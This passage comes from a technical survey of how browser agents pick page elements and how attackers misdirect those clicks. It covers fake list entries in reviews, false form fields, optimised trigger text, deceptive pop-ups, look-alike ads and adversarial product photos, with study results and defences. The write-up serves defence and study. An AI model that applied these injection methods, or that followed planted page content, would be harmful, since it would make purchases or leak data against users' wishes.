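These scores cover whole tasks, so they give only a rough idea of how often a model picks the wrong element. Suppose a task takes ten clicks, each choice is right 98.4% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task. The agent would then finish 0.984¹⁰, or about 85%, of its tasks. In practice, agents recover from some wrong clicks and also fail for reasons unrelated to targeting. A task score also gives a harmless mistake, such as clicking "Previous Page", the same weight as a serious one, such as making an unwanted purchase by clicking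 "Buy Now".

Evidence about click accuracy is more specific to particular models, but mostly qualitative. Vardanyan reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro could not reliably locate small elements in dense grids. In October 2025, OpenAI's Atlas browser often chose the wrong day in a date picker and sometimes spent several minutes retrying. Models that reason better do not automatically click more precisely. *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked more precisely than the otherwise stronger Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7 was roughly level with Sonnet.

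Anthropic distinguishes several kinds of missed click, each with its own causes:

- If every click is off in the same direction, the harness is probably using the wrong scale, as in Han's agent. With the models Anthropic covered in May, its service shrank oversized screenshots without warning. Its newer browser tool rejects them instead, so the developer gets an error.
- If clicks land close to the target but miss, the target may be too small. A 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840×2160 screen is only about 5 pixels wide in a 1280×720 screenshot.
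- If the model clicks a different element altogether, the instruction may be ambiguous, or similar elements may be close together. "Click Submit" is a poor instruction on a page with three submit buttons.

Letting the model zoom in can help with small targets, but drawing a coordinate grid over the screenshot apparently does not. Anthropic found no reliable gain from grids, and Vardanyan found that they failed on the same small controls as ordinary screenshots.

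Anthropic and Stagehand both recommend adding context to ambiguous instructions, as in "the search button in the header". This makes a mistake less likely on the current page, but it brings back some of the dependence on layout that descriptions were meant to avoid. If the site moves its search button out of the header, the instruction becomes misleading.

### An exact click on the wrong button

The harness's lookup is deterministic, so with the same map and an unchanged page, `ref_7` always leads to the same element, whatever the reviews contain. The model's choice has no such guarantee because it depends on all the text in the model's input, including other buttons' names, the reviews, the advertisement and earlier pages. Models also usually generate text with some randomness, so the same list can produce different answers on different runs.

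Suppose the shop adds a row of similar kettles below the reviews, with its own "Next Page" button. The list now contains these two entries, some distance apart:

```
button "Next Page" [ref_7]
button "Next Page" [ref_12]
```

The buttons have different `data-action` values in the HTML, but the list omits that attribute. A Playwright role locator for "Next Page" would find two matches and stop with an error. The model must return one identifier, and each identifier belongs to exactly one element, so a check that the target is unique always passes, even when the request matches more than one entry in the list.

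If the model answers `ref_12`, the harness clicks the centre of the right-hand button as instructed. More kettles appear, and no error occurs. The model treats this as a click on the button for reviews, but the harness has clicked the one for products. This perception gap arises when the model reads the list, before the lookup begins, so a more accurate lookup would not prevent it.

The gap can also arise at other steps. The list may be out of date before the model chooses from it, and after the choice an XPath may lead to a different element or the harness may scale a coordinate wrongly. Version 4 of Stagehand reduces one source of delay by running next to the page inside the browser. In Browserbase's test, this avoided a network round trip of 42 milliseconds for each command, which is short compared with the several seconds a model may take to answer. A review that imitates an entry in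 the list also creates the gap, as in the attack that Choi and colleagues describe.

A person who approves each action may see only the model's description of an element, which may not match the element the harness clicks. Mintlify's *Accessibility snapshots* documents an older format for Playwright's agent commands, in which the model sent both a description, such as "Add to Cart button", and an identifier. The description was for the permission prompt, while the identifier determined the click. If the model had misread the list of elements and sent the wrong identifier, the user would have approved the description and the harness would have clicked a different element.

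Instruction injection can cause a wrong click without a perception gap. If instructions in a review cause the model to buy the kettle, the model and the harness both map `ref_2` to "Buy Now", and the mistake is the decision to click it.

The table compares semantic targeting with the methods from the previous section. It assumes that the shop escapes its reviews and that the model reads the full list, including any frames the harness has merged into it.

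| | Selector | Role locator in Playwright | Semantic targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeatability** | The same DOM gives the same matches, apart from selectors such as `:hover` | The same roles and names give the same matches | The same page can give different elements on different runs |
| **Uniqueness** | Several elements may match; WebDriver takes the first and Playwright stops | Playwright stops if several elements match | The model usually picks one element, even if several fit |
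| **Target missing** | Error, unless another element fits the pattern | Error, unless another element has the role and a name containing the requested text | The model may report no match or choose a substitute |
| **After a redesign** | Works if the attributes or positions it uses stay the same; may silently match another element | Usually survives a move; fails if the role changes or the name no longer matches | Often survives moves and new wording, but without a guarantee |
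| **Who can affect the choice** | Anyone who can change the tags, attributes or positions it uses | Anyone who can add or hide controls, or whose words become part of a control's name | Anyone whose content reaches the model, including reviewers and advertisers |

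## Page text that the model mistakes for a control

The clearest case of data injection on the shop page is a review that imitates an entry in the harness's list of elements. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this attack, which they call "agent data injection", against browser agents in July 2026. The attacker needs only an account that can post reviews, the weakest level of access in the earlier table of who can write to the page.

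### How one review redirects a click

The user again asks for a summary of the reviews. The harness numbers the elements as before, so "Buy Now" is `ref_2` and the stranger's review is `ref_5`. This time, after a few words about the kettle, the review contains a fake list entry for a button named "Read More" with the identifier `ref_2`.

The harness copies the review into the list like any other text. The model mistakes the imitation for a real button that would show more of the review. Reading more of the review would help with the summary, so the model outputs a left-click action on `ref_2`. The harness looks up `ref_2` in its map, finds "Buy Now" and clicks it, which buys the kettle if the shop offers one-click ordering.

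| | With an ordinary review | With the attacker's review |
|---|---|---|
| **DOM** | Three buttons and two reviews | The same elements, with different words in one review |
| **Harness's map** | `ref_2` leads to "Buy Now" | The same |
| **List sent to the model** | Eight entries | Eight entries, one with the imitation in its text |
| **Model's reading of the list** | Eight entries | Nine entries, two of them with the identifier `ref_2` |
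| **Model's answer** | Click `ref_7` | Click `ref_2` |
| **Element clicked** | "Next Page" | "Buy Now" |

The perception gap arises when the model reads the list. The attacker changes neither the buttons nor the map. The review is still a paragraph of text, as the shop intended, and the harness's lookup works correctly.

To aim the click, the attacker has to predict the identifier of "Buy Now", which is easy if the harness numbers elements in page order. "Buy Now" comes before the reviews, so its number stays the same however many reviews customers post, whereas the number of "Next Page" rises with each one. A new banner at the top of the page could shift every number, sending the click to a different element.

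The attacker also has to know what the list looks like. Choi and colleagues read the source code of one agent and reverse-engineered the others, which an attacker could do without access to the victim's computer. According to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, most AI browsers also share the basic design of reading an accessibility tree in which each interactive element has a unique identifier.

### Why an inexact copy works

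The harness's list uses line breaks and the brackets around each identifier as delimiters, the characters that mark where one item ends and the next begins.

Older attacks such as cross-site scripting also plant delimiters, but they target a parser, a program that divides text by fixed rules. If the planted delimiter doesn't match the rules, the parser treats it as ordinary text or rejects it, and the attack fails. A model infers the structure from the text as a whole, so if a passage looks enough like a button entry, the model may mistake it for a real one.

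The shop's escaping does not prevent this, because square brackets have no special meaning in HTML text and pass through unchanged. The harness then adds the review to a list that uses its own delimiters. Choi and colleagues found that web agents in real use do not escape these delimiters, so an attacker can copy them exactly.

Escaping them might not be enough either. Choi and colleagues also tested JSON, a common data format that puts names and text values in quotation marks. Software that writes JSON adds a backslash before any quotation mark inside the content, so that a parser does not read it as a delimiter. Across six models, imitations with these escaped quotation marks still succeeded in 31.3–43.3% of attacks.

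The choice of character made little difference in JSON. On OpenAI's GPT-5.2, attacks succeeded 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks and 38.8% with dollar signs in their place. The overall structure mattered more, and imitations that did not form a complete record succeeded in only 11.8–20.0% of attacks across the six models.

On web-page data, exact punctuation mattered more. The list format in this test put the identifier in square brackets and the element type in angle brackets. The table shows how often different imitations misled GPT-5.2.

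| Punctuation in the imitation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Same as in a real entry | 100% |
| Curly brackets around the identifier | 53.3% |
| Curly brackets around the element type | 40.0% |
| Round brackets around the element type | 33.3% |
| Full stops around the identifier | 20.0% |

A parser for the list would reject all of these except the exact copy. A developer therefore cannot solve the problem by removing one or two characters from reviews.

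### Results on six models

The web-page test had 45 synthetic cases. Choi and colleagues generated the lists in the format of Nanobrowser, an open-source browser agent, and asked each model questions such as which identifier belonged to the "Submit" button. For the attacks, they added a fake button that reused the target element's identifier. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the planted data.

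| Model | Attack success rate on web-page data |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% |

These results are without any added defence. Without an attack, every model answered at least 97.8% of the questions correctly, so they could read the lists.

Every rate in the table is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each model faced only 15 attacks. If so, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash differ by a single case. A result of 5 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 62%, so the difference between the two Claude models could be due to chance. The difference between the two Gemini models, 5 successes versus 14, is probably real.

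The test measured only how often a model misread a list, without a browser, so the rates do not show how often a real agent would buy something. A rate of one in three would still be serious for a shop, because the same review reaches every agent that reads the page.

### Tests on real agents

Choi and colleagues also tried the attack on complete agents, and three of them clicked an element that the attacker had chosen:

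- **Claude in Chrome**, Anthropic's browser extension, was working on a request to summarise customer reviews. It tried to click the fake "Read More" button and clicked the one-click purchase button instead. It asked for confirmation first, but the message did not identify the element. Zenity Labs notes that the extension always has access to the user's signed-in accounts, so an order placed this way would be in the user's name.
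- **Antigravity**, Google's coding tool, can also browse the web. Its list gave the coordinates of each element as well as a number, and a review with false coordinates could direct the click to any position the attacker chose.
- **Nanobrowser** adds the list to the model's input at every step, so the model receives the imitation without having to ask for the page.

The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which used random identifiers that a reviewer could not predict. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI was to shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026.

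These tests show that a posted review can lead to a click in a real product, but Choi and colleagues do not report how often this happens. The rates for the six models cover only the misreading.

The same weakness affects agents that don't use a browser. Choi and colleagues posted a GitHub comment and made part of it look like a separate comment from the project's maintainer. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all believed the maintainer had written that part and ran the command in it. They asked for approval first, but presented the command as the maintainer's fix.

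### Disclosure and later changes

Choi and colleagues reported the problems to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Nanobrowser before submitting their paper. The first three acknowledged the reports, and Nanobrowser had not replied by the time of writing. The paper mentions no fixes.

The paper tested models from late 2025. In *Agent Data Injection*, an undated post about the work, Choi writes that the attack on Claude in Chrome still succeeds with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, but gives no success rate for that model.

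Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a classifier that now compares each action with the user's request before the extension carries it out, and other detectors that scan page content for likely injections. With both in place, none of the attacks in Anthropic's current test succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5.

This is not evidence of a fix for agent data injection, because the announcement describes prompt injection as hidden instructions and mentions neither false list entries nor element identifiers. Whether the classifier would stop the purchase depends on its input. If the input identifies `ref_2` as "Buy Now", the click does not fit a request for a summary. If the input contains only the identifier and the model's own explanation, the click appears to open the rest of a review, which fits the request. Anthropic does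 not specify which input the classifier receives.

The user is also less likely to catch the mistake, because the extension now approves actions it classifies as safe. Users can switch this off and approve each action themselves.

### Earlier work: false form fields

Before agent data injection, researchers had misled agents by adding elements to the page. *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the environmental injection attack, which uses false form fields to collect personal data. The attacker needs much more access to the site than a reviewer has. The paper assumes either a malicious site developer or a contaminated software library that the site's developers have used unknowingly.

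In one example, a user asks an agent to buy a gift card for a named person on GameStop's website. The attacker has added a transparent field to the page, falsely labeled as the place to enter the recipient's name. The agent types the name into that field. A script then sends the name to the attacker and removes the field, and the agent continues with the purchase.

Liao and colleagues built the false field in two ways, either adding a new form or copying the real field and attaching a misleading label to the copy. Both methods change the DOM, unlike the fake review. The harness acts on the field the model selected, but the model is wrong about whose field it is.

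The target was SeeAct, an agent that chooses each action in two stages. It first describes the next action in words, based on a screenshot, and then uses the page's HTML to find the matching element. A transparent field does not show in the screenshot, so the description remains correct. The error occurs in the second stage, called grounding, when the model chooses between the real field and the false one.

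The test covered 177 steps involving personal data, taken from saved copies of real websites. The highest success rate among 72 combinations of model, field type and position was 70%, for a copied field placed just above the real one with OpenAI's GPT-4V as the model. Averaged over all positions, copied fields succeeded in 38% of attempts on GPT-4V and new forms in about 45%. Two versions of LLaVA, an open model, leaked less but were also much worse at the ordinary task.

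The 70% figure represents little beyond what such an attacker could already do. As Liao and colleagues acknowledge, a malicious script can steal whatever a user types into a genuine field, with or without an agent. But it can't steal the user's full request this way, because the user gives that to the agent and never types it into the site. A request to book a flight, for example, may reveal the route, the date and an email address together.

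The agents never typed the full request into transparent fields, because these fields could not affect the stage that relies on the screenshot. When Liao and colleagues made the field faintly visible, GPT-4V typed the full request into it in up to 16% of cases, but the LLaVA models never did.

GPT-4V is now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. Defences also now account for the technique. The detector in *WebSentinel* (2026) examines forms and duplicated elements, among other parts of a page.

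More recent attacks persuade the agent to hand over the data itself. In *LoginTrap*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied real web pages and added a pop-up that presented logging in as necessary to continue. The login page belonged to the attacker. On average, the agents submitted sensitive information in 86% of attempts across different models and 79% across different agent designs. The attacker has to bring the agent to the copy but does not have to compromise an existing site.

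Other researchers have reduced the power an attacker needs. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) describes a shift towards images that an ordinary user could upload to someone else's website.

### Earlier work: optimised text in the accessibility tree

In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (July 2025), Johnson, Pham and Le used a computer search to find text that makes a model issue a particular command. This trigger text does not have to mean anything to a person. The attacker places it in the page's HTML, and the harness includes it when converting the accessibility tree into text for the model.

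The search starts with some initial text and repeatedly replaces small pieces of it. It uses the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output, to find promising replacements. It then keeps the one that makes the attacker's command most likely. To find text that works for many user requests, the search minimises

−Σᵢ log *p*(*y* | *beforeᵢ* + *trigger* + *afterᵢ*)

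Here *y* is the attacker's command, such as a click on element 551. *beforeᵢ* and *afterᵢ* are the parts of the model's input on either side of the trigger, and *i* runs over 25 user requests. A low total means the model is likely to issue the command whichever of these requests the user makes.

The attacker therefore needs control over some text in the page, such as a comment or an advertisement, and a copy of the model from which the search can compute gradients. Like the fake review, the trigger depends on a predictable identifier. In one test, the identifier 551 belonged to a banner advertisement on a tour company's website. If the harness had numbered the page differently, the same command would have clicked something else.

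Johnson and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in the BrowserGym research framework. They searched for a separate trigger for each of five real websites and tested each trigger with 200 user requests. The lowest attack success rate was 83%, on a tour company's site. The attacks failed more often when a request had one obvious action, such as clicking a named logo, because the model was already very likely to choose the correct answer.

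They also looked for a single trigger that would work across many sites to make the agent send login details to an attacker. They searched for it using eight login pages, then tested it on 11 others. The agent sent both the username and the password on three of those 11, and at least one of the two on six.

The triggers did not transfer to two other small models, Llama 2 and Mistral. This seriously limits the attack, because companies do not release the gradients of closed commercial models. An attacker would have to search on an open model and hope that the text also works on the closed one.

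*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found a more effective method that does not require gradients, in which a language model writes and revises readable instructions. On the open model Qwen3-4B, these instructions succeeded in 45.2% of attempts, compared with 24.1% for the gradient search. On GPT-5, the readable instructions succeeded in about 5% of attempts, and 30% of cases had at least one success in four tries. Text optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. The tests used simulated email, banking, travel and chat tools, so the rates may differ on web pages.

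Some optimised text does transfer between models. *SEAL* (2026) tested triggers for tool poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the tools that an agent can use. Triggers based on structural patterns were found using other models but remained effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. Triggers based on contradictions transferred less well. These results are consistent with false list entries succeeding on models from three companies, but tool poisoning is a different setting, so they don't provide a success rate for browser agents.

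### The same review under three targeting methods

Suppose a script or agent needs to load more reviews on the shop page, which already contains the review with the false "Read More" button. The outcome depends on how the program finds its target.

| Targeting method | Result with this review | Worst result if the attacker rewrites the text |
|---|---|---|
| Selector `#next` | Clicks "Next Page" | Clicks "Next Page" |
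| Playwright text locator for "Next Page" | Clicks "Next Page" | Stops with an error, or clicks the review if the script takes the first match |
| Semantic targeting with predictable identifiers | May click "Buy Now" | May click any control whose identifier the attacker can predict |

At worst, the text locator clicks the review itself, which does nothing because the review is a paragraph. A script that searches for "Read More" would match the review, because the shop has no real button with that text, but clicking it would still do nothing.

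Under semantic targeting, a review can redirect the agent's click to a control that the reviewer could never have operated. The model repeats an identifier from the review, and the harness uses it to find the control. The agent is then a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's "The Confused Deputy".

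## Images, pop-ups and layout that redirect the click

The fake review worked because the model misread text. An agent that also looks at a screenshot can pick the wrong element even when every entry in its list is accurate. Suppose a user asks the shop's website for a cheap, brightly coloured kettle, and the harness sends a screenshot with this list:

```
link "Kettle 1.7 L, £24" [ref_3]
link "Kettle 1.5 L, £25" [ref_4]
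link "Kettle 1.7 L, £23" [ref_5]
```

All three entries are for cheap kettles, and none includes a colour, so the model has to choose from the photos. Anyone who can change how one product looks can influence that choice without adding text to the list. An agent that replies with only coordinates depends on the picture for every click.

### Styling that shifts a preference

Ordinary web design can change which item an agent clicks. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and NPR and restyled the first item on each. Their 48 versions changed features such as the item's background colour, size, position, sharpness or lettering, but not its words or what it did when clicked. Four agents scrolled through screenshots of each page and chose an item to click, with 50 runs per version.

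The table shows how often each agent clicked the item, averaged over the five sites.

| Agent | Original page | Most-clicked version | Least-clicked version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 36.4% | 49.6% (orange background) | 5.5% (moved to the sidebar) |
| UI-TARS 7B | 25.6% | 40.9% (larger text) | 6.0% (moved to the sidebar) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.0% | 68.0% (item enlarged by half) | 6.0% (slightly blurred photo) |
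| GLM-4.1v-9B | 28.0% | 77.0% (green background) | 3.0% (moved to the end) |

These are the extremes of 48 versions, so chance probably exaggerates them. The averages are more reliable. Coloured backgrounds raised the click rate by 11.7 percentage points on average, and agents also clicked larger items and items near the top of the page more often. Fonts and text colours had little consistent effect. Individual models still differ, and one purple background cut GLM's rate to 6%.

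The agents were free to choose any item, so none of these clicks was an error. However, a shop that puts a coloured background behind its most profitable kettle will probably sell more of that kettle to agents, as it might to people. A search for hidden instructions would not detect this tactic, because it doesn't use any.

### Pop-ups and false verification requests

Pop-ups are easier for a person to notice and usually easy to dismiss, but agents in 2024 handled them badly. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) tested five closed models of that period, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on desktop and web tasks. On average, the agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared.

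That figure assumes an attacker who knows what the user has asked for and can repeat it in the pop-up. The results for GPT-4o on web tasks show how much this matters:

| Pop-up | Share of steps in which GPT-4o clicked it |
|---|---|
| Repeats the user's request | 62.1% |
| Same, but labelled "advertisement" instead of "OK" | 56.7% |
| Same as the first, but with no text description in the element list | 42.9% |
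| Guesses the request from the page | 8.0% |
| Shows a fake virus alert | 1.1% |

This agent received both a text list and a screenshot with numbered marks. Without the text description, the attacker's message reached the agent only through the screenshot, and the agent still clicked in more than 40% of the steps.

Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the agents could not distinguish pop-ups from the rest of the page.

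Later attacks look more like a normal step in the task. AgentBait, described by Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) in *When Bots Take the Bait*, borrows techniques from scams aimed at people, such as a pop-up that asks for identity verification before a survey can continue. The text of such requests appears in the element list as well as on the screen, so it can also affect an agent that reads only text.

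Wu and colleagues built 500 tasks and ran them on five open-source agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o. The average attack success rate was 67.5%, ranging from 62.6% to 72.0% across frameworks. Requests that fitted the user's task worked best. Those posing as another step in the process succeeded in 76.0% of cases, and those posing as a trusted organisation in 75.8%. When the researchers removed words such as "official" and "government" from the trusted-organisation pages, the rate fell to 61.5%.

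The average combines requests that gave the agent very different permissions. In some, the user had allowed the agent to use all of their information, which makes handing it over less surprising. More worryingly, the agents took the harmful step in 53–55% of the cases where the user had explicitly prohibited it.

Attacks succeeded less often when they sought bank card or identity numbers (56.4%) than when they sought permissions, such as access to the camera (80.9%). The model refused in 72.4% of all failed attacks. In most of the rest, the agent timed out, got stuck or tried to use the wrong element.

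Such failures were more common on copies of 26 real websites, where success ranged from 38.5% to 87.5% depending on the framework. Wu and colleagues argue that the lower rates reflect agents' errors rather than caution. When only successes and refusals are counted, the success rate stays above 70%.

GPT-4o is an old model, but *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary-looking verification and sign-in pop-ups still redirect recent open-weight agents, with or without an element list.

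### Look-alike buttons in advertisements

An advertiser can design a button that looks like one of the shop's own. People encounter this trick on download sites, where the largest "Download" button may be an advertisement.

The harness can make the trick more effective. *SusBench* (2025) describes a test on the Starbucks website with a false button next to the real checkout button and a small "Advertisement" label above the false one. Browser Use, an open-source agent, draws a box around each element it finds, and its box around the false button left out the label. The model may therefore have mistaken the advertisement for the checkout button. An agent with a plain screenshot had a better chance of connecting the label to the button.

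Browser Use's boxes also helped in some cases. On pages with a pop-up advertisement, they marked a faint close button that people and screenshot-only agents sometimes missed.

In *Magnetic Ads*, an early student project, Navot made look-alike advertisements that fooled GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Molmo. This took fewer than five attempts per model, but each was then tested only three times. Navot also hid the trick in a normal-looking advertisement, but tested that version only on a small object-detection model on a laptop.

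In *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025), by contrast, agents never clicked a button that was only part of a banner image, in ten runs per model. Some began to click when the researchers placed a real button element over the banner. OpenAI's Operator ignored that button too and used only the "Subscribe" button in the page's header. These agents had a legitimate way to subscribe, so they didn't need the advertisement.

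The most systematic of these tests is *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), which covers misleading advertisements, camouflaged buttons and false download links. UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicked a deceptive element or followed a deceptive instruction in 23.5% of 200 tasks. Two other models did so in 2% and 4% of tasks, but they completed fewer than a tenth of the tasks, so their low rates don't show that they resist deception.

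A click on an advertisement does less immediate harm than the click on "Buy Now" that the fake review causes, because the false button belongs to the advertiser, not the shop. The greater danger comes if the agent then treats the page that opens as part of the shop and signs in there, as the agents did in the LoginTrap experiments.

### One altered product photo

The least visible method makes small changes to the colours of an image. People see much the same image, but the model responds to it differently. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes WebMirage, an attack that uses such an image to make agents choose a particular product or service.

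At the time of the attack, the attacker controls one picture that an outsider could supply, such as a product photo or a profile picture. The attacker cannot change the DOM, add instructions, alter the user's request or tamper with the running agent. The attacker must choose the picture in advance, but the page around it varies. For example, a kettle the attacker is selling may appear first today and third tomorrow, next to different competitors and with a different label in the harness's list.

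An attack counts as successful only if the browser clicks the attacker's item. Han and colleagues kept only tasks in which the agent had succeeded on the unaltered page and had chosen an item other than the attacker's, so every successful attack changed the agent's choice.

This left 2,250 tasks, of which 1,710 used 13 public websites for shopping, accommodation, tutoring and home services, and 540 used a test shop. On the public sites, the researchers swapped the picture inside their own browser, so no altered image reached a real shop. The table compares WebMirage with three earlier attacks on the same tasks.

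| Agent | EIA | VWA-Adv | Chameleon | WebMirage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, public sites | 6.2% | 14.5% | 16.7% | 90.0% |
| WebVoyager, public sites | 5.0% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 85.4% |
| VisualWebArena agent with accessibility tree, test shop | 9.6% | 8.9% | 18.4% | 96.2% |
| VisualWebArena agent with numbered marks, test shop | 4.8% | 9.3% | 16.6% | 95.8% |
| **Average** | 6.4% | 12.1% | 17.4% | 91.9% |

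EIA originally used false form fields, but here the instruction was placed in the item's text. VWA-Adv alters a picture to change the text the model produces about it, while Chameleon, from *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, alters one to make the model produce a particular command. Han and colleagues adapted all three to this task, so the low rates do not show how well the methods work in the settings they were designed for.

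Once redirected, the agent usually completed the task with the attacker's item. In complete runs with SeeAct, it bought, booked or selected that item in 86.9% of cases, 3.1 percentage points below the rate for the single click. Most runs that failed after the click ran into a login page, a pop-up or a loading error, and the agent rarely changed its choice.

The picture had much less effect when the item was irrelevant to the request, with agents choosing the item in only 1.8–3.0% of cases. An altered kettle photo could therefore lead an agent to buy that kettle for a user who wants one, but these results give little reason to expect it to make an agent buy a kettle while summarising reviews.

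### Why the earlier picture attacks missed

Suppose the attacker prepares a kettle photo on a page where the kettle has label 3. Chameleon tries to make the model answer "click 3". By the time a user opens the page, the shop has added a new product at the top, and the attacker's kettle has label 4. Even if the photo makes the model answer "click 3", the harness clicks a competitor's kettle.

The attack can also fail when the items around the photo change. A photo that the agent picks over two dull grey kettles may lose to a bright red one. VWA-Adv prepares its picture on a single screenshot, and its success rate on rearranged pages was between 0% and 5.5%.

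VWA-Adv also targets the explanation a model may give before naming an element, but the harness keeps only the action and the label. The photo could change the explanation without changing the label. A test that checked only the explanation would then count the attack as a success, even though the browser clicked the right product.

WebMirage accounts for all three problems. Its photo has to work across many arrangements of the page, with the correct label for the attacker's item in each, and the attack targets only the part of the answer that the harness uses. When Han and colleagues targeted the whole answer instead, average success fell from 91.9% to 70.4%. That is still four times Chameleon's rate, so most of the improvement probably comes from handling neighbours and labels correctly.

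The 91.9% figure comes from page arrangements that the researchers had also used to prepare the pictures. On new arrangements, success fell by 1.6–4.8 percentage points for shopping, accommodation and tutoring, and by 5.2–8.1 points for home services. It fell to 80.0% in a harder test on shopping pages, where both the neighbouring items and the target item's position changed. The attack therefore does not depend on the arrangements used to prepare the pictures, though its success rate on a busy live site would probably be below 91.9%.

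### How far the result reaches

The attacker needs to know much more than a reviewer does. Han and colleagues used full access to the model and the agent's code to prepare the picture. They tested six older open-weight models, including LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen2-VL, and no closed ones.

A picture prepared for one model had success rates of 81.2–93.5% on closely related models, but only 4.5–23.8% on unrelated ones. A closed model is likely to behave like an unrelated one, unless it shares components with an open model that the attacker can study. These results are therefore weak evidence that one uploaded photo could control today's commercial agents.

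Researchers are working on attacks that carry over to closed models. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) uses open image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers for a model, to find one change that can be added to any picture. The change is meant to make a closed model respond as if it had been given a different image. The attack targets the model's output, and the earlier attacks showed that changing the output may not change the click.

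*Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on a newer closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study added harmless-looking icons to 885 screenshots from phones, desktops and websites, without covering the correct control. The model clicked the right place on about 98% of the original screenshots. With well-chosen decoys, it missed the correct control in about 22% of cases and clicked a decoy in about 15%. Randomly chosen icons caused a miss in about 3%.

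Those rates count a case as a success if any of up to 15 attempts worked. After the first three attempts, Claude had missed the target in only 7–8% of cases. The attacker could also place icons almost anywhere on the screen, which an advertiser or seller cannot normally do. Even so, the test shows that a capable closed model can mistake a plausible icon for the control it is supposed to click.

WebMirage also succeeded more often when the altered picture was larger. Its success rate was 97.4% when the picture filled 10% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 62.8% at 2%. Small thumbnails may partly explain why home services sites had the lowest success rates of the four kinds of site.

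Processing images before the model sees them weakened the attack, but stronger processing also made the agent worse at its ordinary tasks. The table includes three existing defences for agents. Accuracy without an attack starts at 100% because the researchers kept only tasks the agents could complete.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
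| Slight blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Strong random noise | 58.5% | 45.7% |
| WebSentinel | 98.6% | 86.5% |
| Comparing image captions | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| WebGuard | 100% | 91.9% |

WebSentinel looks for injected text, and the altered photo contains none. WebGuard checks whether an action is risky, but buying a kettle is what the user asked for. A real shop may resize and compress uploaded photos, which did not happen when the researchers swapped the photo locally.

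Replacing the predictable labels with random six-character codes reduced the attack's success on SeeAct's shopping tasks from 93.8% to 11.7%. It also cut accuracy without an attack to 15.9%, so the agents could barely use the new labels. ChatGPT Atlas used random identifiers in a working product, so newer models may cope better with them. Han and colleagues leave open whether the protection would last once a model had learned to use such labels.

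WebMirage applies only to agents that choose from a list of elements. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) targets models that reply with coordinates, altering screenshots to make the click land on an element the attacker chose. In one example, the click moved from a quantity field to the checkout button, so the attack can reach the site's own controls. The attack succeeded 44.9% of the time on one open model and 62.7% on another.

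This attack is less realistic than WebMirage's because it changes the entire screenshot, including parts that no advertiser or seller controls. It also requires full access to the model. Images prepared for one of the two models worked on the other in less than 9% of cases, and ordinary JPEG compression or blurring cut the success rate to below 5%.

### Why the accessibility tree did not help

In the test shop, an accurate text list did not protect the agent from a misleading picture. The agent with the accessibility tree chose the attacker's item in 96.2% of cases, compared with 95.8% for the agent with numbered marks, a difference of about two tasks in 540.

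The tree was accurate, but it listed several products that fitted the request, including the attacker's. The model still used the screenshot to choose among them, so the altered photo could influence the result. The harness then looked up the chosen label correctly and clicked the attacker's product.

An agent that received the tree but no screenshot would be protected, though it could not tell which kettle was brightly coloured unless the shop described the colour in text. A developer could instead use the screenshot only for requests that need it. If the user asks for the cheapest kettle, for example, ordinary code can compare the prices in the DOM.

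The altered photo doesn't affect a script with a fixed selector. The new pixels change no tag, attribute or position, so `#next` still finds "Next Page" and a selector for a particular kettle still finds that kettle.

The selector loses this advantage if a model chose its target. A developer might use Stagehand's `observe` command to find a suitable kettle and save the selector for later orders. If the altered photo influenced that first choice, the script will keep selecting the attacker's kettle even after the seller replaces the photo with a normal one.

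## Checking the chosen element before the click

In most of the attacks so far, the harness correctly looked up the element the model chose and clicked it. Before clicking, ordinary code in the harness can also reject an identifier it never issued, compare the element it found with the one the model described, check whether the page has changed, and ask the user. Two of the measures below start earlier, when the harness writes the list, but they are also meant to stop a misled model from causing a click.

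### Identifiers that a reviewer cannot guess

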